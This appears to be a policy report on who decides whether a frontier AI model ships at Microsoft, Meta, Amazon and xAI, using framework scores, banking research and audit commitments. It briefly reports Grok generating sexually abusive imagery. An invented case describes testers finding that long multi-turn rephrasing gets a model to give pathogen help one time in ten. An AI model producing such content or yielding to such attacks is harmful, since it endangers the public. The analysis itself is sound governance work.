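Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X, and California's attorney general opened one into xAI. The European Commission asked whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's functions before deploying them in the EU, which is the question closest to sign-off. To answer it, X should have to identify some sort of review, and perhaps who conducted it, but companies' replies to such inquiries are usually confidential.

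In February, Ireland's Data Protection Commission began a large-scale inquiry into whether X and xAI had lawfully handled the personal data of Europeans, including children, that Grok processed. The US Federal Trade Commission has also asked several companies, including xAI, how they evaluate the safety of chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers.

SpaceX now carries the legal cost. It faces "numerous lawsuits" over Grok's image features and has promised to defend itself vigorously, according to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site that quoted the company's filing. The OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), a machine-written summary in a database of AI incidents, put the money reserved for possible litigation losses at over $500 million. In August SpaceX reported $354 million, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354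 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). Swift (2026) reported that the company also faced patent and privacy disputes, so neither sum covers the image scandal alone.

The takeover may have made the next mistake more damaging. SpaceX warned investors that it could lose access to some markets because of inquiries into Grok, as had already happened. *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026), a Reuters report in The Star, noted that it was unclear whether such a ban would affect only xAI or SpaceX as a whole. Starlink, the company's satellite internet service, needs permission from national regulators in nearly every country where it operates. A minister angry about Grok can therefore threaten a much bigger business than before, which gives SpaceX's directors a financial reason to ask who approved the next release.

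## How far the decision-makers answer to product leadership

The table below applies the four questions from the start of this report to each company. "Documented" means the company has put the answer in writing, and "inferred" means the answer rests on job titles, filings or press reports. "Unknown" means no public record settles the question.

| | Microsoft | Meta | Amazon | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
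| Who decides? | Executive officers or their delegates (documented); probably Brad Smith and Kevin Scott (inferred) | The chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk (documented); whether the director can approve alone (unknown) | "Senior leadership", for models over a threshold (documented); probably three officers (inferred); for other models (unknown) | Probably Elon Musk (inferred) |
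| Does the company name the person or office? | No | Yes, both offices (documented) | Only the three who receive the testers' report (documented) | No |
| Whom does the decision-holder report to? | Satya Nadella, if it is Smith or Scott (inferred) | The director to Alexandr Wang (documented); Wang to Mark Zuckerberg (inferred) | The head of models to Andy Jassy (inferred); the other two (unknown) | A SpaceX board that cannot remove him, if it is Musk (documented) |
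| What happens if testers disagree? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

If Musk decides on Grok, xAI's decision-maker and product leader are the same person. Meta is close to that, since Wang runs the division that builds the models. Of Amazon's three probable decision-makers, only Peter DeSantis builds and sells models. Microsoft separates the roles most, because neither Smith nor Scott runs the group that builds its models. But their role as the deciding officers is inferred, and they could undo the separation by delegating a decision to that group.

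### One doubtful model at four companies

An invented case helps explain the bottom row. Suppose a company has trained a model that, without safeguards, would help someone with a science degree make a known pathogen. Staff rate it high-risk, train it to refuse such requests and add filters. The company's launch event is three weeks away.

Ordinary attacks on the safeguards now fail, but two testers find that an attacker who rephrases the request over a long conversation gets a useful answer in one attempt out of ten. If the attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. The testers suspect that better attacks exist and want another month to look for them. Their managers reply that one in ten is good by industry standards. There is some basis for this, since the most elaborate attacks on Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 worked more than a quarter of the time.

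**Microsoft.** The doubt has a fair chance of reaching the people who decide. With each capability evaluation, Microsoft requires staff to record "any concerns about the effectiveness or validity of the evaluation". The executive officers receive this documentation along with the recommendation to launch, which they can reject. They must also check that staff acted in good faith, which gives them a reason to phone the two testers.

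Before the officers decide, somebody has to rate the model again with its safeguards on, and staff can recommend a launch only if the rating is medium or low. A safeguard that fails one time in ten does not clearly match any of Microsoft's verbal descriptions of risk. If the team that wants to launch settles on medium, the officers will get an argument for launching, with the doubt in the supporting papers. Microsoft also has a central process to verify before release that staff have dealt with a model's risks, but it has not said publicly whether the people who run it can delay a launch. Its promise to pause when it cannot sufficiently mitigate a risk is little use here, because the testers have shown only that nobody knows whether the risk is too high.

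**Meta.** The director of alignment and risk is responsible for the testing, so they should hear the doubt early and can take it to Wang. Either can ask for more tests, but if the director wants the extra month and Wang doesn't, Wang can approve the launch alone. He could also cite Meta's own example standard, which a model meets if it gives safe answers 40% of the time under typical attacks. This model gives them 90% of the time under a harder attack.

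Publicity gives Meta's testers one protection that testers at the other companies lack. Meta promises that its report on each release will disclose any known problem that might make its safety tests a poor guide to real use. An officer who overruled the testers would have to publish their doubts or break that promise. But the report on the first Muse Spark is dated twenty days after the launch, too late for any doubts published in it to delay the release.

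**Amazon.** Amazon has a threshold instead of a high rating, so the testers must first conclude that the model without safeguards could guide a non-expert to a working weapon. If they do, their doubts get a better hearing than at the other three companies, because the chief security officer and a lawyer receive the same report as DeSantis. Senior leaders then have to review how well the safeguards work. Amazon's one example of adequate safeguards is that they prevent "reliable elicitation of the capability by malicious actors". The three officers could disagree about whether one success in ten is reliable, but an attacker with time to retry would probably think so.

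Amazon has not published who has the final say in that disagreement. If the testers had judged the model to be just below the threshold, they would have had to report their doubts only to whoever runs the ordinary launch process.

xAI promises that its final decision will reflect how robust and reliable the evaluation methods were, so on paper, doubts about those methods are relevant. It also lists another round of risk assessment as an option. But xAI has published no way for testers to raise their doubts with whoever makes the decision, since "employee escalation" covers only incidents and imminent threats.

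Until June 2026, xAI's testers could have cited a numerical limit. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, which would have ruled out one that answered 1 in 10, provided the limit covered persistent attackers. Now the testers would have to persuade their managers, and a manager would have to persuade Musk. Devin Kim's lawsuit alleges a failure between a manager and Musk, accusing Kim's supervisor of ignoring Musk's instructions on safety testing.

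The case would be harder still if the testers feared what the model might do inside the company before launch. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve frameworks. It reports that all four companies had conditions for halting deployment, but only Microsoft and Meta had conditions for halting development. xAI has since promised not to continue developing a model whose risks are unacceptable, so Amazon is the only one of the four without such a commitment. None of the four has published who would order a halt.

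At all four companies, a written objection from the testers does not delay a launch unless someone senior moves the date. At Meta and xAI, that person is also responsible for the product.

### The argument for separation

People who think that the decision should sit outside product leadership usually rely on something like this argument:

1. Whoever answers for shipping a model gains from launching it on time.
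2. Safety evidence is often open to more than one reading, and people tend to choose the reading that suits them.
3. Somebody without that stake would judge the same evidence better.
4. If a launch goes badly wrong, most of the harm falls on people outside the company, so the company's own caution is not enough.
5. The company should therefore give the decision to somebody outside product leadership.

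#### Incentives and ambiguous evidence

Product leaders gain from launching on time, but they also lose from a scandal. After the image-editing affair, xAI faced investigations in several countries, and Musk's other businesses now share the risk. A sensible product leader would consider the risk of a scandal, but can still give it too little weight three weeks before a launch. The harm from a delay is certain, and everybody in the company will notice the delay and know who caused it. A disaster probably won't happen, and if it does, it may be years away and hard to trace to one decision.

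The loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 is a well-documented example of how pressure to deliver affects judgement about safety. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam from the fuel tank had struck shuttles on many earlier flights. Managers had gradually come to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem, and they were under pressure to meet a fixed date for finishing the core of the International Space Station. They could hold this convenient view without lying, because each safe landing seemed to confirm it. Similarly, each AI model released without a catastrophe makes the next safety margin look generous.

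#### What happened when banks appointed risk officers

The claim that most needs evidence is that a disinterested person would judge better. Some evidence comes from banks, because many had appointed chief risk officers before the financial crisis of 2007–08, which tested how well those appointments worked.

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Journal of Finance, 2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli built an index of how strong and independent the risk function was at large American bank holding companies. It included, among other things, whether a bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among its best-paid executives, and how experienced the directors on its risk committee were. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, were less exposed to extreme losses, and had better profits and share returns.

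Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found in a 2012 paper in the Journal of Banking & Finance that, during the financial crisis, banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and return on equity than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Conventional governance measures, such as board independence, mostly made no difference.

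These findings are correlations. A cautious bank may both appoint a powerful risk officer and make fewer bad loans, in which case the officer is only partly responsible for the better lending. Risk officers also don't normally approve each loan. So the research is decent evidence for having a well-paid risk officer who reports to the board, but much weaker evidence for giving that officer the final decision.

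*The Hazards of Expert Control*, a 2017 paper by Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin in the American Sociological Review, found that large American banks held more of the newer, riskier derivatives after appointing a chief risk officer. It suggests two reasons. Many risk officers saw their job as helping the bank to earn more for the risk it took, and trading managers may have policed themselves less once somebody else was responsible for controlling risk.

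#### "Accountability needs one owner"

The last finding is the best support available for Musk's view that safety should be everyone's job. If Meta gave the director a veto, Wang's engineers might stop looking for problems because they assumed the director would find them. When something went wrong, Wang and the director could each blame the other.

This is a good objection to taking the decision away from the product leader altogether, but a weaker one to requiring a second signature, because two people can share a veto without making it hard to establish who approved the decision. At American scheduled airlines, a captain and a dispatcher on the ground share legal responsibility for releasing a flight, and it does not leave unless both believe it can be made safely. The captain remains fully in charge of the aircraft.

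An AI company could quite easily require a second person to agree to each release. The head of models would still approve every release and answer for it, and both people would sign a record that included any objection from the testers. Somebody outside product leadership should therefore be able to stop a release, even if a product leader makes the decision to go ahead.

#### "Outsiders lack the technical knowledge"

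An executive who works outside the laboratory may not know whether ten attempts at a puzzle are enough to find a model's limits. Most of the engineers who do know work for the head of models. A lawyer with a veto might block harmless releases out of ignorance, or approve dangerous ones after a confident presentation.

The Columbia investigators faced a similar problem, because the people who understood the shuttle worked for the shuttle programme. They recommended an independent engineering authority that would control the technical requirements and decide every request to waive one. Engineers would staff it, headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

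The same arrangement would suit testers at an AI company. They could still sit beside the people who train the models and have access to early versions, while someone outside the model organisation set their pay and budget. This is expensive because people with the right skills are scarce, and engineers might be less frank with testers who had left their division. Those drawbacks are serious for a small company, but Microsoft, Meta and Amazon can bear them.

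#### "A separate officer still depends on the chief executive"

Smith works outside Microsoft's model group, but he and Nadella both want Microsoft to prosper. A separate officer at xAI would still work for Musk. If a chief executive wants a launch, moving the decision from one subordinate to another may change very little.

The banking research suggests having the risk officer report to the board, since banks that did so did better. But that works only if the board can stand up to the chief executive. Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes, and SpaceX's directors cannot remove Musk. At those two companies, even a risk officer who reported to the board would ultimately depend on the person most committed to the product. Microsoft and Amazon have no controlling shareholder, so reporting to the board could protect a risk officer there.

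The remaining premise, about harm to outsiders, matters most at Meta and xAI, because if nobody inside a company can reliably refuse its leader, the people who would be harmed need a check from outside.

### What two outside assessments found

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies, including all four discussed here. They worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, and took their 65 criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary treatment), weighted the criteria by importance, and ignored everything a company had published outside its framework. One researcher made the first scores for governance and another for everything else, and two more checked the results for consistency.

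Eight of the twelve companies, including Meta, Amazon and xAI, scored 0% for having an executive risk officer. Microsoft scored 25% because it had a chief responsible AI officer but had not clearly defined her responsibilities. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, though the researchers could not tell whether that officer makes decisions or gives advice.

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies, including Meta and xAI but not Microsoft or Amazon, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. The 37 indicators cover the companies' tests, record of harm and treatment of whistleblowers as well as their frameworks. Reviewers chose their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades.

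| | Microsoft | Meta | Amazon | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Stelling and colleagues, December 2025* | | | | |
| Overall (median of twelve: 18%) | 18% | 21% | 18% | 16% |
| Governance (median: 20%) | 25% | 15% | 21% | 16% |
| Executive risk officer (median: 0%) | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Procedure for go/no-go decisions | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| Is the framework they scored still in force? | Replaced, with the same decision clause | Replaced | Yes | Replaced twice |
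| *Future of Life Institute, summer 2026* | | | | |
| Overall | Not graded | D+ | Not graded | F |
| Safety framework | Not graded | C- | Not graded | D |
| Governance and accountability | Not graded | D+ | Not graded | F |

The scores for go/no-go procedures look generous. Meta's framework at the time gave the decision to an unspecified "leadership team", and Amazon's still does not make clear who decides. Microsoft also had the highest score of the twelve for assigning ownership of risks, 75%, based on executives it does not identify. Stelling and colleagues say that at most companies it is unclear who has the final decision or a veto, and that they scored whether a company describes a procedure, not how good the procedure is. METR's comparison records only whether an element is present, which is an even lower bar, and by that measure all twelve frameworks cover accountability.

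New frameworks and demanding criteria could explain low scores, but this explanation is weakest for governance. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would score 75% on governance, against 39% on analysing risk. Companies already know how to write down who makes decisions, whereas methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet.

G42, an Emirati AI company, has published the membership of its governance board, which consists of its top lawyer, the executive who runs technology risk and two people in charge of responsible AI. None of them has a product title. G42 scored 90% for having a risk committee, while most of the other companies assessed scored zero. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, so they were partly assessing their own advice. Even so, the list of members is more specific than anything Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or xAI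 has published.

Only Amazon's scores describe a framework that is still in force. Microsoft's governance score probably stands, since the company kept the same decision clause. Meta would presumably score better now that it names two offices in writing, and it might earn some credit for its director as a risk officer. xAI's release rule is stricter than the one the researchers scored, but it still doesn't name who decides.

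The institute's grades take account of Meta's new framework, which may help explain why Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The reviewers found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a release decision, so they judged its thresholds "effectively non-binding". xAI's stricter release rule of 30 June partly addresses this, but it came after the institute had stopped collecting evidence. Unlike Meta, xAI did not return the institute's survey, so the reviewers may have missed some of what xAI does privately.

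They thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable as written, but undermined by the company's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement and "other suppression of dissent". In the invented case, a tester who has seen this happen may not press a doubt about a launch.

Even the companies with the best grades have not settled who can block a release. The reviewers urged OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding its Safety Advisory Group, and they could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

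### What outside auditors will add

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, though some later reports list SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

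The signatories agreed to four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and scrutiny by the board, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. In early December they set a 31 December deadline for hiring outside safety auditors and January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Reuters reported that they must also form internal safety teams by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

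The accord is voluntary. Semafor called it "nonbinding" (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026), and Basu summed up part of its message to the companies as "police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The White House is considering whether to give it legal force.

The internal safety team will be the bigger change at xAI. In February Musk dismissed separate safety departments as a way to reassure outsiders, and seven months later his company promised to have one. If he still holds that view, the team may exist mainly to reassure outsiders. The team would matter more if SpaceX published who leads it and whether that person can delay a Grok release. Meta already has safety staff and an internal governance function, so the outside auditor will be the main addition there. The institute's reviewers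 had recommended a check of this kind on Meta's framework.

An auditor with access to internal records could find out things outsiders cannot, such as whether Wang or the director approved Muse Spark 1.1, and why Meta published no safety report on version 1.2. At xAI, the auditor could ask for the names of the risk owners. But auditors normally review a launch decision after it has been made. If they find that a company ignored its testers, the company may be more careful next time, but they do not take part in deciding whether to keep a launch date.

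Much will also depend on who hires the auditors. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the US Congress required a committee of independent directors, instead of management, to appoint a public company's financial auditor and set its fee. If Wang's division hires the firm that checks Wang's approvals, the auditor will have the same problem as the director. The accord's board reviews have a related weakness. Of the four companies, only Meta and SpaceX signed the accord, and their boards have the least power over their leaders. Microsoft and Amazon, whose directors could act more freely, have not promised the reviews.

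The EU Code of Practice subjects Microsoft and Amazon to some outside scrutiny by obliging them to report to the AI Office on their most capable models. Meta has accepted only the accord. xAI has published the least about who makes its safety decisions, but it has accepted the most outside checks by signing up to both the accord and the Code's safety chapter.

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law in the country to do so. A company cannot drop these audits when the politics change, as it could with the accord.

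If the auditors mainly check whether a company has followed its own framework, audits against a vague framework will be easy to pass. An auditor at Microsoft could confirm that an executive officer or a delegate approved each high-risk model, but would have no rule to apply if the delegate worked for the model group. But to confirm that xAI "determined" a model's risks to be acceptable, an auditor would still need evidence that a particular person did so, and xAI would have to record who it was, even if it never published the name.

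Illinois's law may not cover all four companies. If it uses the same computing threshold as California's and New York's, the publicly known training figures for MAI-Thinking-1 and Ergo suggest that neither model would bring its developer under the law. Microsoft and Amazon might then face no audit until they train a larger model.
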